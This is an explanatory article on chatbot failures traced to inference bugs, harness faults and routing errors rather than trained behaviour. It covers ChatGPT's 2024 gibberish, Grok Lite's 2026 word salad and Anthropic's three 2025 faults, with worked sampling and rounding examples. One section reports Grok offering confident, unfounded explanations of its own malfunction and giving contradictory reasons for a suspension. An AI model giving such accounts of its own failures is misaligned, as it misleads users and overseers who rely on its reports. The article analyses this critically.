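# Chatbot failures caused by inference bugs rather than trained behavior

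## How a chatbot's answer is computed, and what an inference bug is

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions by running a large language model, a system that predicts how a text will continue. Training builds the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a huge body of text and, later, examples of good answers. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer. It happens each time a user sends a message and does not change the weights.

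A bad answer can come from training or from inference. A model may have learned a false belief or an irritating habit in training, and every correctly run copy of it will then have the same flaw. Or the weights may be sound, but the software or hardware running them makes an error. Such errors caused the gibberish that ChatGPT produced in February 2024 and the decline in Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Users often cannot tell from the answer alone whether training or inference went wrong, because that requires knowing how the answer was produced.

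### The path of a request

Before a user's message reaches the model, the harness, which is the software around the model, combines it with the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and descriptions of any tools the model may use, such as a web search. The harness also attaches settings that control the randomness and length of the reply. The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the history again each time. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes how OpenAI's coding assistant includes the entire record of previous turns, with tool results, in the next prompt. Prompts therefore grow with the conversation. Their length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. Every model has a limit called the context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens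 for one inference call, input and output together. As a conversation nears this limit, the harness must drop or condense something, and a mistake at that point leaves the model with the wrong text to continue.

A router then follows rules to pick a server, since large services keep copies of the same weights on many machines. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Anthropic's systems, infers from the company's disclosures that it pins each session to particular servers and reserves a pool of chips for long prompts. Pinning saves computation because a server stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed (the key-value cache) and can reuse them when the next message arrives. It also means that a faulty server can give one user bad answers for hours while another user with the same question is unaffected.

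On the server, a program called an inference engine computes the reply. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A request parser reads the prompt and settings, an input processor splits the text into tokens, the engine generates new tokens one at a time, and an output processor turns them back into text. Most of the arithmetic happens during generation. The engine runs a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a GPU or other AI chip. Together they combine the incoming tokens with the model's weights to produce one score for every token in its vocabulary. The engine converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit.

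Each token becomes input for all the tokens after it, so an error in one token affects the rest of the answer. If a fault corrupts one token in a thousand at random, a 500-token answer has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing at least one corrupted token.

### From scores to a chosen token

The conversion of scores into probabilities uses a formula called softmax. If the vocabulary has n tokens with scores u₁ to uₙ, the probability of token i is

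pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / (exp(u₁ / T) + exp(u₂ / T) + … + exp(uₙ / T))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, one of the settings sent with the request.

In a simplified example, the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The model gives "mat" a score of 2.0, "sofa" 1.0 and "moon" −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, their sum is 10.475, and the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Halving the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Doubling it to 2 flattens the distribution to 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, so the engine picks "moon" about one time in eight. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so engines take the token with the highest score.

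Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. Most services first remove the least probable tokens, using one of two common rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The engine then sets all other probabilities to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum. In the example, top-p at 0.95 keeps "mat" and "sofa", because "mat" alone has a probability of 0.705 and the two together reach 0.965. After rescaling, "mat" has a probability of 0.731 and "sofa" 0.269, and "moon" can no longer be drawn. A summary of *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults, gives typical top-p thresholds for Claude of 0.99 or 0.999, which remove only the most improbable tokens.

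*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling and explained why the tail matters. At any given place in a text, tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable, but together they are probable enough that sampling regularly picks one. When the researchers let GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sample from its full distribution, the text drifted into incoherence. When they searched for the most probable continuation instead, the same model repeated one phrase over and over. A fixed k helps only partly, because the number of reasonable next words varies from one or two to hundreds. A small k makes the text bland when many words fit, and a large k lets in nonsense when few do. Top-p adapts the size of the set to each case.

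The rule for choosing tokens caused the gibberish and endless repetition. GPT-2's weights were identical in all of these experiments, and no kernel had malfunctioned.

### Several kinds of chip, split models and rounded numbers

Providers use several kinds of chip because the supply of any one kind is limited and because different chips suit different work. Anthropic (2026) says it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs for better performance and greater resilience. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that by October 2026 the company had added AMD's GPUs and was assigning work among all four with software that had taken years to build, which lowered costs and reduced dependence on any single supplier. OpenAI is also diversifying its chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras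 and a custom design made with Broadcom, and The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* adds Google's TPUs, citing one person familiar with the matter. Each kind of chip needs its own kernels and its own compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. One set of weights thus has several implementations, and any of them can go wrong separately. InfoQ (2025) reported that developers who discussed Claude's 2025 faults emphasized this difficulty.

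A large model also has to be split across chips, mainly because one chip doesn't have enough memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, and Nvidia's widely used H100 chip holds 80. Splitting the model, called sharding, gives each chip a portion of the weights. The chips work at the same time, which also speeds up the answer, and exchange partial results at every step. Each chip may have scores for only part of the vocabulary, so finding the most probable token requires comparing scores across chips. These exchanges can cause errors that wouldn't occur on a single chip. One bug that Liu and colleagues catalogued was in vLLM, a popular open-source engine, which failed to synchronize the starting points of its random number generators across the machines that shared a model.

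Chips store weights and scores in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, so they have to round them. The two formats that matter most here are bf16, with 16 bits, and fp32, with 32. Both use one bit for the sign and eight for the order of magnitude, so they cover nearly the same range. The remaining bits, seven in bf16 and 23 in fp32, hold the significant digits, which gives bf16 a precision of two to three decimal digits and fp32 about seven. Between 2 and 4, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so scores of 2.000 and 2.005 both round to 2.0 and tie, whereas fp32 keeps them distinct. Providers accept the lower precision because bf16 halves the memory each number takes up and the time needed to move it. When one calculation mixes formats, however, two steps that should give the same most probable token may give different ones.

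### Telling the kinds of failure apart

An inference bug is an error in sending a request to the right servers, in computing the model's probabilities or in choosing tokens from them. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the gibberish of 2024 to such a bug, in which kernels gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. A harness fault is an error or a bad setting in the harness that gives a correctly run model the wrong input or settings. Willison (2026) pointed to harness faults as the cause of two months of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. An infrastructure fault is any cause of failure outside the weights, whether an inference bug or a harness fault. A trained behavior is a pattern in a model's answers that comes from the weights and persists when the model runs correctly.

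Symptoms are a poor guide to which of these has occurred. Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs in five open-source engines and found 102 in which the engine kept running but produced the wrong tokens. The output was garbled characters in 37 cases, meaningless text in 20, and an excessively repeated string in 13. The last two look much like what Holtzman and colleagues got from a correctly computed GPT-2 with an unsuitable sampling rule. These counts don't show how often bad answers come from the engine, because Liu and colleagues removed every report that turned out to be a user's mistake. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, included such mistakes. Of its 239 cases of incorrect functionality, 63 were caused by a wrong configuration setting and 35 by problems with numerical computation or the compression of weights into smaller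 formats.

A counterfactual test identifies the cause of a failure better than symptoms do. Engineers run the same weights, with the input and settings that the developer intended, on a reference implementation, a version of the computation that they trust to be correct and that is usually simpler and slower than the live service. If the failure persists, it is a trained behavior. If it disappears, the cause is in the infrastructure. To find out where, the engineers run the reference implementation again with the exact input and settings that the live model received. If the failure returns, the input or settings were wrong and the harness is at fault. If it does not, the error arose in routing, computation or sampling, and the failure is an inference bug.

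Imagine a railway company whose chatbot helps travelers plan journeys. One week, its answers to long questions become incoherent halfway through. The engineers run one of these questions on the reference implementation, then replay the exact prompt from the server's log there, and get a sensible itinerary both times. Since the prompt and the weights were fine, this is an inference bug. The engineers eventually trace it to a new kernel that assigns the wrong positions to tokens beyond position 4,096.

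A month later, travelers complain that the chatbot forgets where they are going. The reference implementation gets the destination right when given the full conversation, but makes the same mistake when given the logged prompt. The log shows that the harness has been shortening long conversations from the wrong end, dropping the latest messages. The fault is in the harness, because the destination was missing from the conversation the model received.

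The chatbot also tells every traveler to reach the station 45 minutes early, even for a suburban train. This advice isn't in its instructions. The reference implementation, given the intended input, produces the same advice as the live service, so this is a trained behavior, and the engineers have to look for its cause in the training rather than the server code. Perhaps the training examples contained a lot of advice about airports.

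Sampling is random, so one good answer from the reference implementation is not enough for this test. If the live service fails in one answer out of a hundred, the engineers need about 300 clean runs before they can say with 95 percent confidence that the reference fails less often (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). They can avoid much of this work by comparing the two sets of probabilities directly, before any token is drawn. Two correct implementations will still differ slightly if they add numbers in different orders, because rounding makes a sum depend on its order. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. The engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference counts as an error. The test is also inconclusive on some inputs, because the failure depends on both the weights and the infrastructure.

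The test also requires access to the model's weights. Only the companies and their partners have the weights for ChatGPT and Claude, but anyone can run the test on an open model. One of the bugs that Liu and colleagues describe was found this way, when a model served through vLLM produced different tokens from the original version of the same model. The cause was an error in vLLM's code for rotary position embedding, which many models use to track the order of tokens.

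### What counts as a root cause

After identifying a failure as an inference bug, engineers still need to find its root cause. A root cause consists of a change that removes the failure when reversed, and an explanation of how that change produced the failure. For the railway chatbot's word salad, the change is the new kernel, and restoring the old one fixes the problem. The new kernel assigned wrong positions to tokens after the 4,096th, which scrambled the word order that the model's predictions rely on.

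Both the account and the reversal are necessary. A rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version of software, settings or weights, often ends an incident within minutes. But if the release contained a new kernel, a new router and revised instructions, the rollback shows only that the cause was somewhere among them. An account without a reversal is even weaker evidence, because any large codebase contains bugs, and an engineer who looks for one after a wave of complaints will probably find it, whether or not it is related to the complaints. A reproducer, a minimal input or piece of code that triggers the fault on demand, helps with both because engineers can use it to undo one change at a time and watch the result.

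Liu and colleagues applied a similar standard when they labeled their bugs. They used error traces, attempts to reproduce each bug, developers' comments and the code changes that fixed it to establish which part of the code had failed and how. They excluded reports that were still open because the cause of an unresolved bug may be unclear.

A failure can have more than one root cause. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google runs its services, says the investigation after an incident should find all of them. For example, a new release can expose an old bug that had been harmless until then. Either reversing the release or fixing the old bug removes the failure, but engineers who only reverse the release will run into the bug again.

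The definition is not limited to software. The railway chatbot's 45-minute advice would also have a root cause if someone could show that training without the airport examples makes the advice disappear, and explain how those examples carried over to trains. Reversing that cause would mean retraining the model, at least partly.

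## Gibberish from ChatGPT in 2024 and from Grok in 2026

On the afternoon of February 20, 2024, California time, ChatGPT users began posting nonsensical answers they had received. Griffin (2024) reported in *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* that one person who asked "What is a computer?" got paragraphs of nonsense, including the phrase "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science". Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reported that ChatGPT, while apologizing to another user for earlier mistakes, wrote "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". The article also described answers that drifted into Spanish and Latin, and a jazz recommendation that ended by repeating "Happy listening" more than a dozen times.

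Bathgate's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* says the fault seemed to be confined to GPT-4, then the most powerful model in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* mentions a user who saw it in ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version.

At least one screenshot attributed to the bug was probably a joke. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT bug caused AI to spout nonsense* (2024) reprinted a long tirade about hating humans, supposedly ChatGPT's answer to a programming question. The text is almost word for word the speech of a murderous computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". A fault that scrambles the choice of tokens would not leave a long quotation intact.

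### The timeline

OpenAI announced the problem on its public status page and said seven minutes later that it had identified the cause. The page now shows times in UTC, while press reports from those two days used US time zones. After conversion, the times in the reports match those on the page except for the time of resolution.

| Notice | OpenAI's status page (UTC) | Press reports (converted to UTC) |
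|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Feb 20, 23:40 | Feb 20, 23:40 |
| Cause identified | Feb 20, 23:47 | Feb 20, 23:47 |
| Monitoring | Feb 21, 00:59 | Feb 21, 00:59 |
| Resolved | Feb 21, 07:14 | Feb 21, 16:14 |
| Write-up published | Feb 22, 01:02 | no time given |

Of the two times, which are nine hours apart, the later is better supported. Gizmodo gave it as 11:14 a.m. Eastern and Inquirer Technology as 8:14 a.m. Pacific, both of which are 16:14 UTC. A news agency report, Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), counted more than 16 hours before OpenAI declared the service normal. Griffin's article, published at 16:56 UTC, still gave "monitoring" as the latest update, which would have been almost ten hours out of date if the page's present time were right. A forgotten time-zone conversion does not explain the gap, because in February San Francisco is eight hours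 behind UTC and New York is five. But both times are 14 minutes past the hour, so they probably refer to one notice whose hour changed when somebody converted the page's records.

Neither version shows how long the fault lasted. A reporter for 404 Media's *ChatGPT Started Speaking Gibberish* got normal answers on Wednesday morning while OpenAI was still monitoring, so the fix may have worked hours before OpenAI declared the incident resolved. The start is just as uncertain, because the seven minutes are the time between two public notices, and OpenAI's engineers may have been looking for the cause well before the first.

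### What OpenAI's explanation means

OpenAI (2024) attributed the gibberish to "an optimization to the user experience" in a write-up of little more than a hundred words, but did not describe the change. Engineers usually call a change an optimization when it makes software faster or cheaper to run, and faster replies would improve the user experience. The phrase suggests that OpenAI had recently altered something in the service, and nothing in the write-up suggests that it had retrained the model.

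OpenAI then located the bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. It wrote that the model had picked "slightly wrong numbers", which produced word sequences that made no sense. It added that inference kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. A configuration could mean the type of chip, the number of chips that share a model, or the software installed on them. A bug limited to certain configurations would explain why some people saw nothing wrong, since their requests could have gone to servers with a different setup. It would also explain how the bug got past testing, if OpenAI tested the new code only on setups where it worked.

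The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" could mean either that the engine calculated the right probabilities and then output the wrong token number, or that the probabilities were corrupt.

One possible error is a wrong token number, as when "mat" is token 5,634 but the engine outputs 5,635. A vocabulary's numbering mostly reflects how common each piece of text was when engineers compiled it, and has little to do with meaning, so token 5,635 might be a scrap of computer code or the end of a Russian word. The user would see fragments unrelated to the subject. *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT?*, a forum question, gives a hypothetical variant in which the numbers for "I love ice" come out as "Is there lake". If the error affected only the text on the screen, the model would keep reading its own correct tokens, and the answer would be a kind of cipher, equally garbled throughout.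 If the engine also fed the wrong number back into the model, the text would get worse as it went on.

Corrupted probabilities would look more like a temperature set too high, which many users suspected at the time. Bathgate quotes one who had experimented with the setting, which OpenAI lets developers vary from 0 to 2, and found the output "almost completely unstable" above 1.5. A simplified example shows why the effect is so abrupt. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the one sensible token has a score of 15 and all the others have a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the sensible token has a probability of 97 percent. That falls to 73 percent at 1.2, 18 percent at 1.5, and less than 2 percent at 2, because raising the temperature reduces the sensible token's exponential weight much faster than the combined weight of the other 99,999. A kernel that made every score a sixth too small would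 have the same effect as a temperature of 1.2. Top-p sampling would exclude some of the unlikely tokens, but a smaller and smaller share of them as the distribution flattened.

The outputs that users posted look more like this. Most of the words are real and in nearly grammatical order, as in "the pool to the land to the top of the seam", from an answer that 404 Media reproduced. Many are also related to the question. "Web" and "mouse" belong in an answer about computers, and an engine that picked neighboring token numbers would probably not have produced them.

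However, the output can look the same when the probabilities are correct but the engine chooses the wrong token. Engines that use top-p sampling often sort the tokens by probability before drawing one. If a faulty kernel then picks the wrong place in the sorted list, the wrong token is still fairly probable, and so related to the topic. Gizmodo paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the bug was in the step where the model chooses probabilities, but OpenAI had written "numbers", and it is impossible to tell from the screenshots whether the probabilities or the choice was wrong.

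### Why a small error rate ruins a long answer

Suppose a fault gives each token a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A 200-token answer (about 150 English words) then has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.87. About half of all answers go wrong within the first 69 tokens, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

An answer of this length would contain two wrong tokens on average. These errors matter more than two wrong words in a letter would, because the model uses them as input for the rest of the answer. A correctly computed model can often recover from one odd word, so the share of ruined answers would be lower than 87 percent. But each further error makes the text so far look less like sensible prose, and the model tends to continue nonsense with more nonsense.

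This matches what people saw in February 2024. One user quoted by Popular Science wrote, "Starts off ok but then it gets drunk", and a Reddit poster quoted by Gizmodo also noticed that answers began normally before they became incoherent. The gibberish can also affect later answers. The harness resends the whole conversation with each message, so even a model on a healthy server will receive the earlier gibberish as part of its prompt.

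The assumption of independent errors is probably wrong for the service as a whole. If only certain GPU configurations were faulty, errors would have clustered in the answers from those machines. In the extreme case, where 1 percent of servers get every token wrong and the rest get none wrong, the overall error rate is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of answers contain errors. The 87 percent figure therefore applies to answers from an affected machine and does not estimate the share of ChatGPT users who received faulty answers.

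### How complete the diagnosis is

OpenAI never published that number, nor the share of answers that went wrong. It did not release the faulty code, name the kernel or the hardware, or describe the optimization. It did not say when the fault began or confirm that only GPT-4 was affected. "Rolled out a fix" could mean that engineers restored the old code or repaired the new code. OpenAI also did not explain why its tests had missed the bug or how it would catch the next one. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) ended with the question of whether such a failure could be prevented. When Popular Science asked about the cause, OpenAI referred the magazine to the company's status page.

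OpenAI disclosed much more about an outage on December 11, 2024. In a postmortem, it reported that the disruption lasted from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific and gave separate recovery times for ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and its API for developers. It also identified the change responsible, a new system for collecting measurements from its servers, and described the server clusters involved.

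The February diagnosis meets about half of the standard for a root cause. It vaguely names a change, and the problem ended after a fix, but it doesn't explain how the change produced the failure beyond attributing it to the kernels. A full account would state which operation the kernel got wrong, on which configuration, and why that led to these particular tokens. Ideally, it would also include a reproducer so that other engineers could check it.

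There are still good reasons to believe what OpenAI did publish. The company had the weights, servers and logs, so it could run the comparison that outsiders could not. The fault appeared suddenly and disappeared within a day, which fits a software change much better than something learned in training. OpenAI also doesn't always claim to have found a cause. Griffin recalled that when users complained a few months earlier that GPT-4 had become lazy, the company replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that model behavior could be unpredictable. The February incident is a well-supported case of an inference bug, though its exact mechanism remains unknown.

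### Grok's word salad

Two and a half years later, users reported a similar problem with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI. Starting on August 19, 2026, a version called Grok Lite gave some users strings of unrelated words, according to their reports. One person who wanted a PDF got several paragraphs of them, with "planets can practical and often cheese" in the opening line, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Another typed the word "balls" and received a reply that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* also reports that source links in one user's answers led to websites about reinforcement learning, a method for training AI.

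Unlike ChatGPT's answers, Grok's made no sense from the first words and had almost no grammar. An error rate of 1 percent can't explain this, because the first dozen tokens of an answer would nearly always be right. Either the fault must have affected almost every token, or the text that the model received must have already been damaged. Yet most of the words are common English ones, whereas drawing tokens completely at random would produce far more word fragments, code and foreign scripts. The probabilities therefore seem to have still favored common words to some extent but lost their connection to the question.

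An inference bug could have this effect, such as a kernel that garbled the model's calculations about the prompt, and so could a harness fault that set the temperature far too high. The American Bazaar found no similar reports about Grok on X, Musk's social network, which suggests that the cause was specific to Grok Lite. The fault could still have been in Grok Lite's servers, settings or model.

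The technology site TechCrunch, which reported the story on August 20, could not reproduce the fault, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't real. If one answer in a hundred is gibberish, a reporter who tries 20 questions has an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing nothing unusual. The chance is higher if the fault is confined to a few servers that don't handle the reporter's requests, or if engineers have already fixed it. The failed attempt does rule out a fault that affected every user all the time.

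The only explanation came from Grok's account on X. In reply to a complaint, the account called the gibberish a "rare temporary generation glitch", noted that xAI's status page listed no incidents, and advised the user to regenerate the answer or start a new chat. The advice was reasonable because a new chat removes earlier gibberish from the prompt and may reach a different server. But The American Bazaar reported that some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page.

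xAI does not appear to have published a cause since. It does comment on some failures: two weeks later, the company apologized for an outage that hit Grok and other firms that use its computers, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. An outage is easier for a provider to notice than gibberish, since a server that returns nonsense promptly still counts as running. Even for outages, a clean status page proves little. StatusGator, a service that tracks other companies' status pages, once recorded a 28-minute failure of Grok's chat that xAI never acknowledged.

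### Chatbots' accounts of their own faults

The phrase "temporary generation glitch" hardly goes beyond describing the symptom, and it doesn't specify whether the kernels, the settings or the weights were at fault. The bigger problem is that a chatbot probably wrote it.

A language model's input does not include the state of the chips it runs on, the results of its kernels or the complaints of other users, unless the harness supplies them. Grok cited the status page in its reply, so it may have had access to the page, but the page contained nothing about the fault. Grok would have needed a count of failed answers across the service to know that the glitch was rare.

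Grok's reply was also coherent, so the part of the system that wrote it was working at that moment. It came from the account on X, where nobody had reported gibberish, and the complaints were about Grok Lite. A copy of the model on a working server has no special access to information about a broken one. A copy on the broken server could not have described the problem either, because its description would also have been gibberish.

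Models learn from text in which companies often apologize for temporary glitches, so a chatbot is likely to offer this explanation whatever the cause. The explanation is evidence of an inference bug only to the extent that the chatbot is more likely to give it when a bug is responsible. Suppose Grok would blame a temporary glitch 90 percent of the time when an inference bug was responsible, and 85 percent of the time when something else was. Someone who thought a bug was 50 percent likely should then raise that estimate to about 51 percent after reading Grok's explanation.

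Grok had already shown how unreliable such explanations are. When X briefly suspended it in August 2025, it gave users at least three contradictory reasons for the suspension, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (2025).

The chatbot may not always write the posts on Grok's account. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, the same account published a detailed explanation of the instructions that had caused them, which Willison (2025) quoted under the account's name. The explanation reads as if engineers who had examined the system wrote it. A reader who sees only the account's name cannot tell whether a post reports an employee's findings or was generated by the chatbot.

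In August 2026 this confusion spread into the record of the incident. Gizmodo treated the glitch remark as a chatbot's reply and compared asking a chatbot about its malfunction to asking a dog to do math. The American Bazaar presented the same words as a company statement. Then *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reported that xAI had acknowledged a temporary bug and that the problem was resolved. To someone who reads only the database, this looks like the company admitting an infrastructure fault, but the source appears to be one sentence that Grok may have generated without any information about the cause.

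A chatbot's account would be more useful if the harness gave the model access to server logs and the model cited the entries it relied on, because engineers could then check them.

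## The three faults behind Claude's decline in August and September 2025

Anthropic published far more about its 2025 faults than OpenAI or xAI did about theirs. In early August, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate faults and described them on September 17 in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which included dates, percentages and code.

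The faults affected different versions of Claude. Opus was the largest and most capable, Sonnet was in the middle, and Haiku was small and cheap. Customers could use the models through Anthropic's apps, its API (the interface for developers' software), or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

### Timeline

| Date (2025) | Event | Models and platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 5 | The router starts sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 |
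| Aug 12 | Misrouting starts on Bedrock, where it peaks at 0.18% | Sonnet 4 |
| Aug 25 | A misconfigured optimization starts to corrupt output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API |
| Aug 26 | New sampling code exposes a compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's API |
| Aug 27 | Misrouting starts on Vertex AI, at less than 0.0004% | Sonnet 4 |
| Aug 28 | Corrupted output ends on Opus | Opus 4.1, and Opus 4 according to the postmortem |
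| Aug 29 | A load-balancing change increases the misrouting | Sonnet 4 |
| Aug 31 | Misrouting reaches 16% in the worst hour | Sonnet 4 |
| Sep 2 | Anthropic rolls back the misconfigured optimization | Sonnet 4 |
| Sep 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and rolls back the sampling code | Sonnet 4 (routing), Haiku 3.5 (sampling) |
| Sep 12 | Anthropic rolls back the sampling code on another model | Opus 3 |
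| Sep 16 | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 |
| Sep 18 | The routing fix is complete on Bedrock | Sonnet 4 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The postmortem dates the new sampling code to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page, says the compiler fault ended on September 5 instead of September 4. Time zones could explain both differences, but not a discrepancy about Opus 4. According to the postmortem, that model's output was corrupt until August 28, but IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of an earlier status notice, shows that Anthropic was still rolling back the change on it at 17:02 UTC on August 29. The date for Bedrock is a day after the postmortem came out, so Anthropic must have either given a planned date or revised the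 text later.

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025, Anthropic extended Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, enough for more than 75,000 lines of code, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). The company set up separate servers for very long prompts. From August 5, before the longer window was on sale, its router mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, and the answers were worse.

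At first, this happened to 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread requests over servers to avoid overloading any of them. The change sent more short requests to the long-context servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. Undoing the change would presumably have brought the rate back to 0.8 percent but no lower, since the router had been misdirecting requests for more than three weeks before it. Anthropic corrected the routing rules.

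Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. On Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18 percent of requests, or about one in 550. On Vertex AI, the rate was below one in 250,000, and the misrouting began one day after Anthropic made the million-token window available there.

Some users fared much worse than these averages suggest because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each, and the router misdirects 5 percent of the 2,000 messages. If it picks them independently, about 64 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one or two. If it is perfectly sticky, five people get 20 bad answers each, and the other 95, who notice nothing, will think the five are exaggerating when they insist that Claude is broken.

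Anthropic reported that about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected could have been much lower, because people who program with Claude send a lot of messages. The 30 percent includes both people who got a single odd answer and people who had problems all week. Anthropic didn't publish how the misrouted messages were distributed among users, so the figure measures how widely the fault spread but not how much harm it did.

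The postmortem also doesn't explain why servers built for long prompts gave worse answers to short ones. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a thread of comments from the day after publication, Kellogg (2025) presumed that those servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, customers got answers from different weights than the ones they had asked for.

The weights could also have been identical. Engineers often extend a context window by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position. In the simplest version, the engine divides every position by five, so the millionth token gets the number 200,000, still within the range used in training. Neighboring tokens are then only a fifth of a position apart, even in a short prompt, and the model may confuse their order more easily. The long-context servers may also have saved memory by compressing the key-value cache, the stored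 results for earlier tokens. In all these cases the failure is an inference bug, because the request went to the wrong server and correct routing removed the problem. But if Kellogg is right, an engineer who tested the weights from the faulty servers on a reference implementation would have reproduced the bad answers and might have wrongly blamed training. The test works only with the weights that the customer should have received.

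### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run Claude on Google's TPUs. An optimization meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, such as the Thai word for "hello", and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

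OpenAI left open in its 2024 write-up whether the probabilities or the choice of token had gone wrong. Anthropic's description makes clear that the probabilities were wrong, which is why the usual safeguard, top-p sampling, could not help. Suppose a Thai greeting replaces "moon" in the "The cat sat on the" example, so that top-p at 0.95 normally excludes it. If a fault raises the greeting's score from −1.0 to 4.0, its probability rises from about 3.5 percent to 84 percent. Top-p then keeps the greeting and "mat" and excludes "sofa".

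The status notice of August 29 had described the symptoms differently, as "lower intelligence", malformed responses, and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. A tool call has to follow an exact format, so one stray token can make it useless, whereas a reader can skip a stray Thai word in an English paragraph.

The same notice dated the Opus 4.1 problem from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28 and attributed it to a new release of the inference stack, the software that runs the model. The dates match those in the postmortem, so the two accounts almost certainly describe one fault. Anthropic seems to have discovered the fault's extent model by model. It rolled back Opus 4.1 first, then realized that Opus 4 had the same problem, and left the bad configuration in place for Sonnet 4 until September 2.

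Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test should catch Thai characters in an English answer, but it will miss a fault that replaces one English word with another.

### How a rounding error hid a compiler bug

The compiler fault goes back to a problem Anthropic noticed in December 2024. Its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, even though the engine should always choose that token at that setting. The engineers deployed a workaround that avoided the symptom without removing the cause.

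The cause was rounding. Claude's engine computes next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but a TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. The TPU compiler, XLA, is therefore allowed to switch some operations to fp32 to save time. Because of this mix of formats, different operations identified different tokens as the most probable.

Suppose the highest score is 10.070. Between 8 and 16, neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the engine stores this score as 10.0625. Another operation has found the maximum in fp32 and kept it as 10.070. When the engine then looks for the token whose score is at least as high as the maximum, it compares 10.0625 with 10.070, and the right token fails the test. If both operations used the same format, whether bf16 or fp32, the two numbers would be equal and the token would pass. A score of 10.100 would pass even with mixed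 formats, because bf16 rounds it up to 10.125. The fault occurs only when the highest score rounds down, so it affects some tokens and not others.

Losing the most probable token is much worse than losing an improbable one. For example, when a line of code needs a closing bracket, the model might give the bracket a probability of 0.999. If the engine drops the bracket, it scales up the total probability of the other tokens from 0.001 to 1 and draws one of them, which is almost certainly wrong.

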